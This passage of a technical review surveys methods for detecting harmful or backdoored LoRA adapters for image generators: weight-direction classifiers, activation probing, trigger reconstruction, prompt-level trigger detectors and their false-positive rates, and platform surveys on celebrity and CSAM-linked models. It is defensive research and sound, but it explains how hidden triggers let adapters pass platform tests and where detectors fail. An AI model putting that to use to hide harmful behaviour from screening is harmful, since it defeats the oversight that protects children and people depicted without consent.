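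Something similar happens in real adapters. *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (2026) used adapters for a diffusion model that looks for flaws in microscope slides. Two adapters trained on the same images from different random starting points had nearly perpendicular updates. The updates were much more alike when two adapters shared a starting point but were trained on different sets of images.

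A calculation by Africa and colleagues offers an explanation. In LoRA training, B starts at zero and A starts at random values A₀. After one training step of size η, the update is

ΔW = −ηw(A₀ᵀA₀a)ᵀ

The random start scrambles the cue but does not change w. This is exact only for the first step, but it fits the team's finding that replacing u₁ with the input direction v₁ lowered the AUROC from 0.979 to 0.822.

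Real updates have more than one term. If the main term has strength τ and the strongest part of the remainder has strength r, the angle θ between u₁ and the main term's output direction satisfies

sin θ ≤ r/(τ − r)

when r is less than τ. If r is a fifth of τ, u₁ is off by at most about 14 degrees. If r is half of τ, the formula guarantees nothing. In the microscope adapters, which could have had 16 terms per layer, two terms typically made up 90% of the update's squared size. The one-rule picture is therefore a simplification but not a wild one.

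### Results on harmless adapters

Africa and colleagues trained 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in seven categories: 300 on faces of a particular apparent age, 300 on a particular genus from a wildlife collection, 100 each on birds, scenes and objects, 47 on textures and 10 on types of land cover. They chose each adapter's rank, learning rate and optimiser at random. The AUROC averaged 0.976 over seven tests, each separating one category from the rest.

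The classifier did less well at naming the category. Its accuracy averaged 76% across categories, and it often confused birds, scenes, textures and wildlife with one another. But it needed few training examples, reaching an AUROC of about 0.87 with three adapters per category and 0.97 with 80. This matters because harmful examples for training a screen will always be scarce.

The team also compared u₁ with other summaries of the same updates.

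| What the classifier reads | Numbers per adapter | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading output directions | 37,440 | 0.985 |
| u₁ alone | 12,480 | 0.979 |
| Eight largest strengths in each layer | 128 | 0.959 |
| Average of each update | 12,480 | 0.872 |
| Overall size of each update | 16 | 0.850 |

The paper gives u₁ as 0.979 in this comparison and 0.976 elsewhere. The last row shows that sixteen numbers measuring only the size of the updates separate the categories fairly well, even though the training settings were random. A classifier will use size if its input includes it. Using u₁ as the input prevents this, because u₁ always has length 1.

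Age is the category closest to the real problem. On the 300 face adapters, the classifier separated children, youths and adults with an AUROC of 0.993. All the faces were synthetic and came from one dataset, so differences between datasets can't explain the result. But about 100 adult adapters are too few to show whether the false positive rate is low enough for a large platform.

A screen also must not flag adapters that have nothing to do with age. The team applied the age classifier to 627 adapters for unrelated subjects. The highest probability it assigned to any age group averaged 0.367 across adapters, compared with 0.333 for an even split, and never exceeded 0.7. The true rate of mistakes above 0.7 is therefore probably below about 0.5%.

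They repeated this on 100 adapters for people without an age label, again got no confident answers, and took this as evidence that the classifier responds to age and not to faces in general. The result could also mean that the classifier learned something narrower than age, tied to how the team built its age collection. People have an age whether or not anyone labels it, so if each of these adapters had learned one person, a classifier that could read age should have given confident answers for many of them.

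Another experiment used 270 adapters trained on mixtures of adult and child faces, from 10% to 90% children. Although the classifier was trained only on unmixed adapters, its probability for "child" rose steadily with the share of children, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match in order). The probability passed 50% when children made up about 55% of the faces, so an auditor who used 50% as the cutoff would miss most adapters in which children were a minority. A classifier trained specifically to find a minority did better, separating adapters with 5% to 10% face images from those with none at an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88.

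The age result also held up when the team altered the files. Rescaling the weights left the AUROC at 0.992, as the algebra predicts. Storing them with only 4 bits per number gave 0.990, and adding random noise as large as the weights gave 0.985. Random noise is a mild test because it doesn't target the detector. The team withheld two other alterations that were moderately effective at evading it, so these figures don't show that the detector would withstand a determined uploader.

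### Weights compared with activations

Africa and colleagues ran Gaussian probing on the same kinds of adapter, with 1,024 noise inputs and 30 steps. The table gives AUROCs.

| Test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | u₁ | Gaussian probing | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven categories | 0.976 | 0.986 | 0.993–0.995 |
| Apparent age | 0.993 | 0.967 | not reported |
| Genus | 0.987 | 0.860 | not reported |

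Gaussian probing was better at recognising birds, scenes and textures, while u₁ was better at recognising age, genus, objects and land cover. Combining them raised AUROC only slightly, but the practical gain was substantial. On the 860 adapters measured both ways, the share classified correctly, averaged across categories, was 74% for u₁, 82% for Gaussian probing and 88% to 90% for the combinations. One combination used the prediction of whichever classifier was more confident, which was u₁ for 52% of adapters.

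The two methods therefore make partly different mistakes, which makes one useful as a second check on the other. A platform could compute u₁ for every upload and run Gaussian probing only on adapters that look suspicious or uncertain. This would take far less compute than probing everything, but an adapter that clearly passed the u₁ check would never be probed.

The comparison probably understates how well Gaussian probing works. The Institute's team recorded activations only at the middle of the network, while Suriyakumar and colleagues combined several layers. The middle also looks like a poor choice for this task, because u₁ had an AUROC of 0.783 when the team computed it from the middle alone, compared with about 0.96 from the layers before or after it.

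### Why raw weights failed when u₁ succeeded

Suriyakumar and colleagues found weights much less useful for detection. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, their raw-weight classifier distinguished two harmless datasets about as well as it distinguished a harmless dataset from an adult one, so it was recognising datasets rather than harmful content. On adapters from Civitai, a classifier that saw only the size of each layer's update did about as well as one that saw the weights, which explains why equalising the sizes hurt the raw-weight classifier. On real CSAM adapters, the raw-weight classifier's AUROCs were between 0.68 and 0.87, far below those of Gaussian probing.

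Both sets of results can be right, partly because the classifiers use different information. The raw-weight classifier used a random compression of the weights, which keeps the size of the update, the scrambled cue and the output direction. u₁ keeps only the output direction, so equalising the sizes of the updates doesn't affect it. When the Institute tested this, the AUROC stayed at 0.992.

Civitai's adult adapters also had higher ranks and learning rates, which gave the raw-weight classifier a shortcut. The Institute's team removed it by choosing settings at random. They then checked whether u₁ could reveal an adapter's rank, learning rate or optimiser, and got AUROCs of 0.51, 0.55 and 0.43, which is roughly chance. This is good evidence that u₁ doesn't reveal those three settings, but the check didn't cover the training software or the base model version, which might differ between CSAM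 adapters and ordinary ones.

u₁ also reflects the source dataset to some extent. In the seven-category test, most categories came from their own dataset, so a classifier could have succeeded by recognising the source. The team checked this with birds, which appear in two of their collections. A bird detector trained on both had an AUROC of 0.957. Training on one collection and testing on birds from the other gave AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.85, depending on the direction. Africa and colleagues conclude that u₁ encodes the bird and not merely its source. Both scores are well above chance, so u₁ does encode something about birds, but the drop suggests that recognising the source contributed a good deal to the 0.957.

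Nobody has yet tested u₁ on the adapters where raw weights failed, which would be the decisive comparison. An authorised organisation that holds CSAM adapters could run this test on a secure computer without a GPU. The security restrictions that limited Gaussian probing on FLUX would therefore matter much less.

### What the tests leave out

The Institute's team used no CSAM adapters and no sexual images of any kind, so the age experiments address age but not sexual content. A detector that flags adapters for children's faces would also flag a parent's adapter for family portraits. Requiring a match from a second detector for adult content would still flag an adapter trained on ordinary pictures of children and lawful sexual images of adults. It is unknown whether u₁ looks different when both attributes appear in the same images.

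Every adapter in the collection had one subject, but people often train on mixed sets of pictures or continue training someone else's adapter. If an adapter has learned two subjects roughly equally well, u₁ may mostly reflect one of them, or a blend of both. Reading the top three directions should help, though it barely changed the results on single-subject adapters.

As with Gaussian probing, each base model needs its own detector, but the method also worked well on other base models. On SDXL, the AUROC was 0.997 for the seven categories and 0.987 for age, and on FLUX.1-schnell it was 1.000 and 0.978. Grävinghoff and colleagues trained a single network to compress adapters of two ranks into a shared format, but only for one base model.

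The detector doesn't use changes to the text encoder, so it would miss adapters that change nothing else. It would also miss adapters that don't change the attention layers, which are the only layers it uses. These make up about a fifth of the uploaded adapters whose structure the Institute's team could determine. This second gap looks easier to close, because u₁ from the other layers worked just as well in a test on 120 adapters from four categories, with an AUROC of 0.998.

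Earlier studies disagree about which layers matter. Duszenko and Bielak found that cross-attention carried most of the information and that many self-attention layers were near chance. Liu and colleagues found the opposite for painting styles, with clustering scores of 67% for cross-attention, 95% for self-attention and 97% for feed-forward layers. They suggest that cross-attention mainly reflects the prompt's meaning, and their prompts used random identifiers instead of words for the style. A detector covering all layers would depend less on how the uploader wrote the captions.

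### Finding a subject nobody has named

A classifier can only recognise the categories it was trained on. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using the other half of the decomposition, the leading input directions v₁ and v₂, to find words that the adapter responds to. A program scores how closely the encoded form of each candidate word lines up with those directions, then combines and varies the best words over many rounds. The method generates images only at the end, from a shortlist of prompts, to see which prompts give consistent pictures that the base model doesn't produce.

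For an adapter of Brad Pitt, the winning prompt was mostly gibberish but contained "brad" and "pitt" inside longer strings. Across Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters for real people, invented people and anime characters, the method's pictures differed from the true subject by an average of 0.114, where 0 is a perfect match. A prompt search given images of the subject scored 0.183. A separate test compared the method with PAIA at detecting whether an adapter had learned a given subject. The published rates are consistent with a test of 51 adapters with two questions each, in which PAIA got five answers wrong and the new method got two wrong. That difference is too small to rank them, but PAIA needed to be given the subject in advance.

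The input directions classified content poorly in the Institute's experiments, but they work well here because the task is to find a cue. Training with a meaningless string instead of a name roughly doubled the average error.

An auditor looking for CSAM couldn't lawfully run the final stage, which generates images. Skipping it raised the average error only from 0.114 to 0.130, so the word search alone finds most of what the full method finds. The auditor would then have a list of words for an investigator to interpret. A lawyer should still review the method before it is used, because searching for revealing prompts could raise the same question of intent as searching for revealing noise inputs, which Suriyakumar's team avoided.

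### Full fine-tunes and merged models

For a full-size model, an auditor who has the base model can subtract its weights and compute u₁ from the difference. Africa and colleagues tested only adapters, and there is reason to expect weaker results from full fine-tuning, because u₁ captures less of an update when no single term dominates it. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA introduces strong new directions into a weight matrix, while full fine-tuning mostly makes small changes to the existing ones. *VectorFit* (2025) found that the update from full fine-tuning of a language model was spread over many directions, and that even the weakest were often above zero.

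Other results are more encouraging. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) compared the weights of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, before and after fine-tuning. It described the leading directions of the weight difference in words, and a language model judged most of them relevant to the new training data. After fine-tuning on flower pictures, for example, the descriptions included "alpine flowers". The method needed none of the training images and worked for both full fine-tuning and LoRA. *Watch the Weights* (2025) monitors fine-tuned language models by checking whether their activations on new text align with the leading output directions of the weight difference. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned language model describe its own changes. This approach wouldn't transfer directly to image generators,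 which can't answer in words.

If the auditor subtracts the wrong base model, the difference is meaningless but can still look like a genuine update. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) describes a published language model whose weights were unrelated to those of its supposed base, with a cosine similarity of 0.00. On one measure of how widely the difference was spread over directions, it scored 0.077, close to the 0.080 of a genuine update and far from the 0.336 of random noise. An auditor should therefore first compare the two full sets of weights, which are normally almost identical for a fine-tuned model and its true base.

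Merged models are harder still, because when someone blends a harmful adapter with others, the harmful direction ranks first only while it is the strongest part of the mixture. Africa and colleagues prove this for an idealised case and show that reading several directions helps when the harmful one has dropped only a few ranks. They report no experiments on merged adapters, and Qiu and colleagues also list merging as untested. A platform that uses u₁ should treat a clean result on a merged model as uninformative and try to obtain the original parts.

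## Finding hidden triggers

An adapter may pass a platform's tests because its harmful behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a particular word. This is a backdoor, and the word is its trigger. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines a backdoored diffusion model as one that works about as well as a clean model on ordinary inputs but produces something its maker chose when the input contains the trigger. This output may be one fixed image, a patch stamped on every image, an added object, a replaced object (such as a cat where the prompt asked for a dog) or a change of style.

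In a backdoored adapter, a trigger word brings out something the adapter otherwise appears unable to do. A trigger word alone doesn't mean an adapter is backdoored, because many people train with a made-up word to call up their subject.

The trigger can be text in the prompt or a pattern added to the starting noise. The altered weights can be in the text encoder, the denoising network or a LoRA adapter, as *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) notes. An auditor who examines only the denoising network could therefore miss a backdoor in the text encoder.

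Ordinary prompting will rarely find a trigger. Even if the auditor knew that the trigger was two words from a list of 10,000, there would be 100 million pairs to try. At 1.74 seconds per image, trying each pair once would take a single GPU about five and a half years.

### Reconstructing a trigger in the noise

The first detectors for diffusion models worked out the trigger from the model itself. An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, did this for triggers in the starting noise. Adding a fixed pattern τ to random noise shifts its average from zero to τ, and a backdoored network has learned to carry a shift of this kind through the generation steps. The auditor searches for a pattern that makes this quantity as small as possible:

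‖E[M(ε + τ)] − λτ‖

M is the network's noise prediction at the noisiest step, ε is random noise, and λ is the share of the shift that should remain after the step. The average is over many draws. The auditor then adds the pattern to fresh noise, generates a batch of images and measures how similar they are, because a backdoored model tends to produce the same picture every time.

An and colleagues reported that their method distinguished 151 clean models from 296 backdoored ones with close to 100% accuracy. It requires the model's full weights and a set of clean models as a baseline for how similar a model's generated images normally are.

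*TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) retested Elijah and reports much worse results. Under one attack, Elijah gave every model the same label. Under another, it correctly labelled 3% of the models in one group and 62% in the other, where one group was clean and the other backdoored. *TERD* also notes that the right λ depends on the attack, and that Elijah's fixed value of 0.5 is a compromise between two attacks.

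TERD avoids choosing λ. When the trigger r is present, a backdoored network's prediction differs from the true noise by some unknown multiple of r. That difference is the same for every draw of noise, so subtracting the errors for two draws cancels it:

[F(ε₁ + r) − ε₁] − [F(ε₂ + r) − ε₂] ≈ 0

Here F is the network's prediction. If the trigger has the value 2 at some pixel and the unknown multiple is 0.4, the prediction is off by 0.8 for both draws and the difference is 0. The auditor searches for a pattern that makes the difference 0, with a penalty that discourages the trivial answer of no pattern. On a clean model the search still ends with a pattern near zero, so a large pattern is evidence of a backdoor.

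TERD correctly classified all 100 clean models and all 120 backdoored ones. A detector trained on models that generate tiny images also worked on models that generate larger face images, which suggests that an auditor may not need clean examples of every kind of model. But zero false alarms on 100 clean models is still consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 3%.

Neither method is very relevant to the adapters that platforms screen, because both were tested on models that take no text prompt and were trained on small image datasets. Mo and colleagues left out text triggers because they thought that cleaning the text encoder or having people inspect prompts would easily deal with them. Later results suggest that this was optimistic. Text triggers are probably the greater concern for a platform, since anyone who knows the word can type it.

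Reconstructing triggers also raises a legal problem. Elijah generates images from the recovered trigger, which could create CSAM if the trigger produces it. TERD bases its decision on the trigger pattern itself, but one stage of its search runs a ten-step generation from the candidate trigger. Without that stage, TERD correctly classified only 33% of one group of models and 89% of the other.

### Screening prompts for a trigger

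Most detectors for text triggers run a prompt through the suspect model and look for signs that the prompt contains a trigger. This suits a company that runs an image service, because some of its users may know the trigger and type it. A platform that has only an uploaded model file would have to guess a prompt that contains the trigger.

*T2IShield* (2024) uses cross-attention maps to detect triggers. Each word in a prompt normally has its own map, showing which parts of the picture draw on it, but a trigger can make all the maps look alike. One version of the test measures how much the maps differ overall, and another uses covariances to compare their finer structure.

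*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes two other common detectors. NaviT2I masks each word in turn and measures how much the network's activations change early in generation, adjusting for how much masking the word changes the prompt's meaning. If one word has an unusually large effect, the auditor treats it as a possible trigger. UFID, which needs only black-box access, makes small changes to the prompt, generates an image from each version, and flags the prompt if the images are too similar.

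UFID works well if the trigger always produces one fixed picture, but poorly if the trigger only turns dogs into cats, because the rest of the image still varies with the prompt. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead checks individual objects. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a vision model lists those in the image. If the prompt asks for a dog with an umbrella and the image shows a cat with an umbrella, the program removes "umbrella" from the prompt, generates more images and checks whether the cat keeps appearing. This second check reduced the average false positive rate from 93% to 15%. The method assumes that the auditor knows the possible kinds of hidden result, and it tests for changed objects, patches and styles.

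Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, designed a detector for auditors who can't see a company's weights but can get logs of its model's noise predictions. At each step they compute the mean squared difference between neighbouring predictions, D_t, and flag the prompt if at any step in the chosen range

D_t > μ_t + k_t·σ_t

The cutoff at step t is μ_t + k_tσ_t, where μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation over 500 clean prompts and k_t varies between 2.5 and 6. For example, if clean prompts average 0.010 at some step with a standard deviation of 0.001, and k_t is 4, the cutoff is 0.014. The average AUROC over five attacks was 0.908. A regulator could include logging in an agreement with a provider, but would have to trust the provider to supply complete logs.

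### The same detector with very different scores

Three papers from 2026 tested older detectors against BadT2I, a widely studied attack that plants a text trigger through poisoned training examples. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the third. The table gives the detectors' AUROCs.

| Detector | Access | *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* | *Backdoor Sentinel* | *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics* |
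|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | White-box | 0.998 | 0.514 | 0.846 |
| NaviT2I | White-box | 0.999 | 0.954 | 0.969 |
| UFID | Black-box | 0.287 | 0.452 | 0.714 |

T2IShield's score is almost perfect in one column and at chance in the next, although both tests used the covariance version of the detector, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and captions from the same collection. The two tests may have used different triggers, but Wang and colleagues tried two triggers, and T2IShield's better score was only 0.578. NaviT2I's results differ much less between the two columns.

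Each of these papers proposes a new detector and ranks it at or near the top, so an auditor should want a comparison from a team without a detector of its own. Lin and colleagues have implemented nine attacks and four defences in a shared codebase, which should make such a comparison easier.

Detectors also perform worse when the trigger is less conspicuous. In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, AUROC fell to 0.549 for NaviT2I, 0.137 for UFID and 0.055 for T2IShield on an attack whose trigger blends into natural sentences. An AUROC of 0.055 is far below chance and means that T2IShield nearly always rated triggered prompts as more normal than innocent ones. Reversing its ratings would give an AUROC of 0.945, but an auditor facing an unknown backdoor couldn't know to do this.

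The paper's own method strengthens and weakens the attention scores and measures how the network's response changes. Its AUROC of 0.929 on this attack shows that it separated triggered prompts from clean ones well, but it classified only 65% of prompts correctly because the cutoff it had learned from 1,000 clean prompts was poorly placed.

False positives are a serious problem even with easier triggers. In the *BlackMirror* tests, the average false positive rate was 49% for UFID, 45% for T2IShield, 15% for BlackMirror and 9% for NaviT2I. (The paper's text gives BlackMirror's rate as below 5% for replaced objects, but its results table lists 14% and 10% for two such attacks.) NaviT2I's recall was about 85%. If a service received a million prompts a day and 100 of them contained a trigger, NaviT2I would catch about 85 of those and wrongly flag about 93,000 clean prompts.

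### Adapters and newer models

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics* tests a detector on a backdoor hidden in a LoRA adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The detector learns from clean prompts how the attention, latent and predicted noise normally change from one denoising step to the next, and flags prompts that depart from this pattern. It reached an AUROC of 0.983 on the adapter, compared with 0.918 for NaviT2I, 0.819 for T2IShield and 0.682 for UFID.

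Wang and colleagues tested detectors on a backdoor planted with DreamBooth. NaviT2I scored only 0.658, while their own detector scored 0.813. They suggest that NaviT2I missed the backdoor because the disturbance came in the middle and later steps, and NaviT2I mainly examines the first. A detector that does well on one customised model may therefore do poorly on another.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer, the AUROC was 0.927 for the new detector, 0.825 for NaviT2I and 0.401 for UFID. These results show that a trigger can disturb generation in a transformer in ways a detector can measure. But the only attack tested alters the text encoder, so it remains unclear whether the detectors would find a backdoor in the transformer's own weights.

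All these studies used general captions or image requests as their innocent prompts, so they don't show how often a detector would flag the ordinary trigger word of a harmless adapter. False alarms seem likely with NaviT2I, because it looks for a single word with an unusually strong effect, and an adapter's trigger word is meant to have that effect.

### From the trigger to what it produces

Some detectors can also identify the trigger. The method in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics* replaces each word of a flagged prompt with words that carry little meaning and checks whether the suspicion score falls. It recovered every word of the trigger in 98.5% of prompts for the backdoored adapter and in 89.2% when the trigger was a whole sentence.

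An auditor who finds a trigger may still not know what it produces, because a hidden advert, a joke or abusive material could all give the same kind of signal. Generating an image with the trigger is unlawful if the suspected content is CSAM. An organisation authorised to hold known abuse images could instead put the trigger in the prompt and compare the model's denoising error on those images with the base model's. This would test for the content without generating anything, but the method would first need testing on harmless backdoors.

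### Recovering a hidden subject from an adapter's weights

A platform that has only an uploaded file would prefer a method that finds the hidden subject without the trigger. PAIA did this in one limited sense, in that it still recognised subjects whose trigger words were unrelated to them. Africa and colleagues tried a harder case using u₁, the leading output direction of an adapter's weight change.

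They trained 60 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 that learned to link faces of a particular age only to a rare trigger word. The training data also included harmless images, meant to keep behaviour normal without the trigger. Another 60 matched adapters learned age without a hidden trigger. They then tested whether a classifier using u₁ could separate adapters for children, youths and adults.

| Age group | AUROC, age hidden behind a trigger |
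|---|---|
| Child | 0.96 |
| Youth | 0.68 |
| Average of all three groups | 0.83 |

For the adapters that learned age openly, the average was 1.00. The figures for hidden age imply an AUROC of about 0.85 for adults.

The paper compares its average AUROC of 0.83 with a "chance floor" of 0.33, but the chance level for AUROC is 0.5. The 0.33 figure is the accuracy expected from guessing among three equally common ages. AUROC here measures how well the classifier separates one age from the other two, so its chance level doesn't depend on the number of ages. The average is still well above chance, but the youth result of 0.68 is much less impressive, at 0.18 above chance instead of 0.35. If the 60 adapters were split equally among the ages, sampling error alone would make any true youth AUROC from about 0.53 to 0.83 plausible.

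The child result is the most useful for safety, and it remains strong at 0.96. It suggests that hiding a subject behind a trigger doesn't necessarily hide it in the weights, since the adapter still has to store what the trigger brings out. But the classifier appears to have learned from other adapters with the same kind of hidden trigger. A platform would more likely have adapters that learned age without a hidden trigger, and would need to know whether a classifier trained on those also works on adapters with one.

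Africa and colleagues could also perfectly separate the 60 backdoored adapters from the 60 open ones. This doesn't establish that u₁ detects concealment, because the backdoored adapters had also been trained on extra harmless images. Many people innocently add such images to stop an adapter from distorting everything else the model draws. A fairer test would include harmless adapters trained with the same recipe and an openly stated trigger word. Overt versions of the recipe seem rare, appearing in 22 of the 13,224 uploaded adapters whose detailed settings were readable, so even a small false positive rate could produce more false alarms than real finds.

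The experiment didn't test backdoors in the text encoder, which u₁ doesn't cover. An adapter's file shows which parts of the model it changes, so a platform can at least identify adapters that change the text encoder and test them separately. Gaussian probing can include the text encoder, but its averaging may hide behaviour that appears only with the trigger.

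## What surveys of model-sharing platforms show

Researchers trained most of the adapters in these experiments themselves, so the results don't show what people upload to public platforms or how rare harmful adapters are there.

### Adapters of real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, collected data on every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, with about 14.9 million downloads in total, and 80% were LoRA adapters. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

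This count covers models that depict real people, whether or not they are intended for making NCII. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of these models "sexy", 0.2% "nude" and 0.1% "nsfw". The share that people use for NCII may well be higher, because Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason not to advertise that use.

Uploaders also leave out tags for things they have no reason to hide. In a separate sample that the team labelled by hand, 96% of the models of real people depicted women. If the same is true of the "Celebrity" models, about 33,000 of them depict women, yet only 6,883 have the tag "female". A missing "nude" tag is therefore almost no evidence about a model.

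The hand-labelled sample covered 15,349 models whose names mentioned Stable Diffusion or Flux, after the team had removed those with few downloads.

| Models of real people | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

The share was 44% among the Flux adapters uploaded to Civitai in December 2024. The comparison between platforms is rough because the Civitai sample included only LoRA adapters and the download cutoffs differed. Only 257 of the models of real people, about 12%, also had names that suggested sexual content, usually because they depicted adult performers.

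Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, so they can't say what the models produce. They found no models designed for photorealistic pictures of children, but reading names and descriptions would reveal such a model only if its uploader was open about its purpose. People also mostly share these models in more closed settings. The data end in December 2024, and the platforms' rules may have changed since.

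### What adapter files record about training

Africa and colleagues collected descriptions and file metadata for 63,288 image adapters from one large platform. Among the adapters whose base model they could identify, 69% used a version of FLUX, 18.5% used SDXL and only 4% used Stable Diffusion 1.5. Researchers have run many of their detection experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so they have tested least on the kinds of adapters that are most common on this platform. The mix was different in Hawkins's sample, where Stable Diffusion models outnumbered FLUX models by about 2.5 to 1.

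Training software often writes its settings into the adapter file. In this survey, 21% of adapters had a detailed record, including the learning rate, information about the images, and how often captions and trigger words appeared. Another 45% came from a program that records only the base model, the length of training and one trigger word, and the remaining files varied.

The 13,224 detailed records allow a limited search for backdoors. A rare trigger word appeared in 12.4% of them, and 1.6% showed regularisation, the use of extra harmless training images. The team's own backdoored adapters combined the two, as did 22 of the adapters surveyed. If the two choices were unrelated, about 26 would combine them by chance (0.124 × 0.016 × 13,224), so the count gives no reason to suspect hidden backdoors. It doesn't show that backdoors are rare either, since the survey could detect only those whose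 makers had left the settings in the file.

Of the detailed records, 49.5% showed that the text encoder had been trained, so a detector that ignores the text encoder would leave part of many uploads unchecked.

### Signals that don't require examining the weights

The uploader controls the description, tags, example images and training record, and can omit or falsify any of them. Civitai's rules on real people mainly covered what visitors could see on the site, so a model could stay up as long as its example images weren't explicit. A platform could still act on an uploader's admission without any technical test. For example, one uploader of a model of an adult performer wrote that it was "trained by nsfw dataset".

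Users usually report a model only after people have started downloading it, and a report depends on someone finding the model and objecting to it. The person a model depicts may never learn that it exists, and people who wanted the model have little reason to report it. Kale and colleagues describe the industry's detection of harmful models as primarily reactive. Hugging Face's policy prohibited content published without the consent of the people represented, but the platform hosted nearly 200 of the models of real people in Hawkins's sample.

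Some platforms block files that appear on lists of known harmful models. They compute a cryptographic hash, a short code derived from the whole file, and compare it with the codes on the list. Two different files practically never share a code, so a match is very strong evidence that the upload is the listed model. But even a minor change to a file changes its code, so the check misses altered copies as well as new models. Kale and colleagues add that finding models to list can mean visiting hidden sites dedicated to child abuse, which carries serious legal and psychological risks.

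Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM and was removing about 5 to 10 models a month. These figures can't show how common such models are, since some attempts may have involved the same file and nobody knows how many the platform missed.

Hash lists for images work differently, because an image hash can still match after small changes to the picture. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) had shared more than 12.1 million hashes of known abuse images and videos with 78 companies by the end of 2025. A platform can check example images against such a list, but not model weights, and a newly generated image won't match.

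Model fingerprints show which model another was derived from, although checking one usually means running the model. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation*, look for inputs that make a source model produce nearly the same picture with every random seed. If a suspect model does the same with those inputs, it probably derives from that source. The fingerprints still worked after fine-tuning, which helps in ownership disputes. They are less useful for safety screening because harmful and harmless adapters for FLUX share the same parent. An authorised organisation could in principle fingerprint a known harmful model and look for its descendants, but it would need the original model, and this method generates images, which would be a legal problem for CSAM.

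### Counts of AI-generated abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that works to remove abuse images from the internet, identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The 40% increase in the headline compares six months with twelve, so the monthly rate rose by more than that, to about 2.8 times its 2025 level.

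Other IWF figures for 2025 look inconsistent with these. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives 4,586 images, about 1% of all the images IWF recorded as child sexual abuse that year. It is unclear why this differs slightly from 4,512. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives 8,029, but that total includes videos, so it is not comparable with the 2026 figure, which covers only still images, as InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) notes.

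The IWF can count only what it finds and recognises as AI-generated. According to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026), IWF analysts look for obvious mistakes in the picture, among other signs, but the IWF reports that some AI images now look like ordinary, badly lit photographs. The count therefore probably misses some of the most realistic images.

NCMEC's figures need more careful reading. NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child exploitation from companies and the public. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* and *Generative AI (GAI)* give the final figures for 2025. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) gives an earlier total, and Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* examines the figures for the first half of 2025.

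| Published figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 485,000 | First half of 2025 | Company reports with any link to generative AI, including 380,000 from Amazon |
| More than 1 million | 2025, early total | Reports with any link to generative AI |
| 1.5 million | 2025, final total | Reports with any link to generative AI |
| 1.1 million | 2025 | Amazon's reports of possible CSAM in AI training data |
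| 182,000 | 2025 | Reports of offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-generated CSAM |
| 158,000 | 2023–2025 | Images and videos that NCMEC staff labelled as AI-generated |

Kale and colleagues give a slightly lower figure for the first half of 2025, more than 440,000.

Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It had scanned its training data for matches with known abuse images and ticked the form's "Generative AI" box. It had deliberately set a loose threshold, which it said gave "a high percentage of false positives". Zewe says all 1.5 million reports were of AI-generated CSAM, which is wrong for at least the 1.1 million from Amazon.

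The 182,000 reports are closer to what most readers would assume the total means, but they also cover three kinds of activity. About 7,000 concern users who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM, and 30,000 concern attempts to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt. The other 145,000 concern people who used AI to "engage or alter" an abuse file, and these reports contain no prompt. A separate 133,000 reports had some link to AI but too little information to classify.

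Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume". That looks too reassuring given NCMEC's later breakdown, although the breakdown doesn't show how many of the 145,000 reports involved new material.

### How many flags would be correct

These statistics don't show how many models are harmful, and one adapter can produce any number of images. The following example therefore assumes that 100 of every 100,000 uploaded adapters are harmful and that a test catches all of them. The highest false positive rate in the table, 4.21%, comes from the text of Suriyakumar and colleagues' paper and applies to harmless FLUX adapters. The last column assumes that a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each flag.

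| False positive rate | False alarms | Total flags | Share of flags that are correct | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.21% | 4,206 | 4,306 | 2% | 1,076 hours |
| 1% | 999 | 1,099 | 9% | 275 hours |
| 0.1% | 100 | 200 | 50% | 50 hours |

If a platform received 5,000 adapters a day, 100,000 would arrive in 20 days. At that rate, the work in the first row would take about nine people working full-time, and the work in the last row would take less than half of one person's time.

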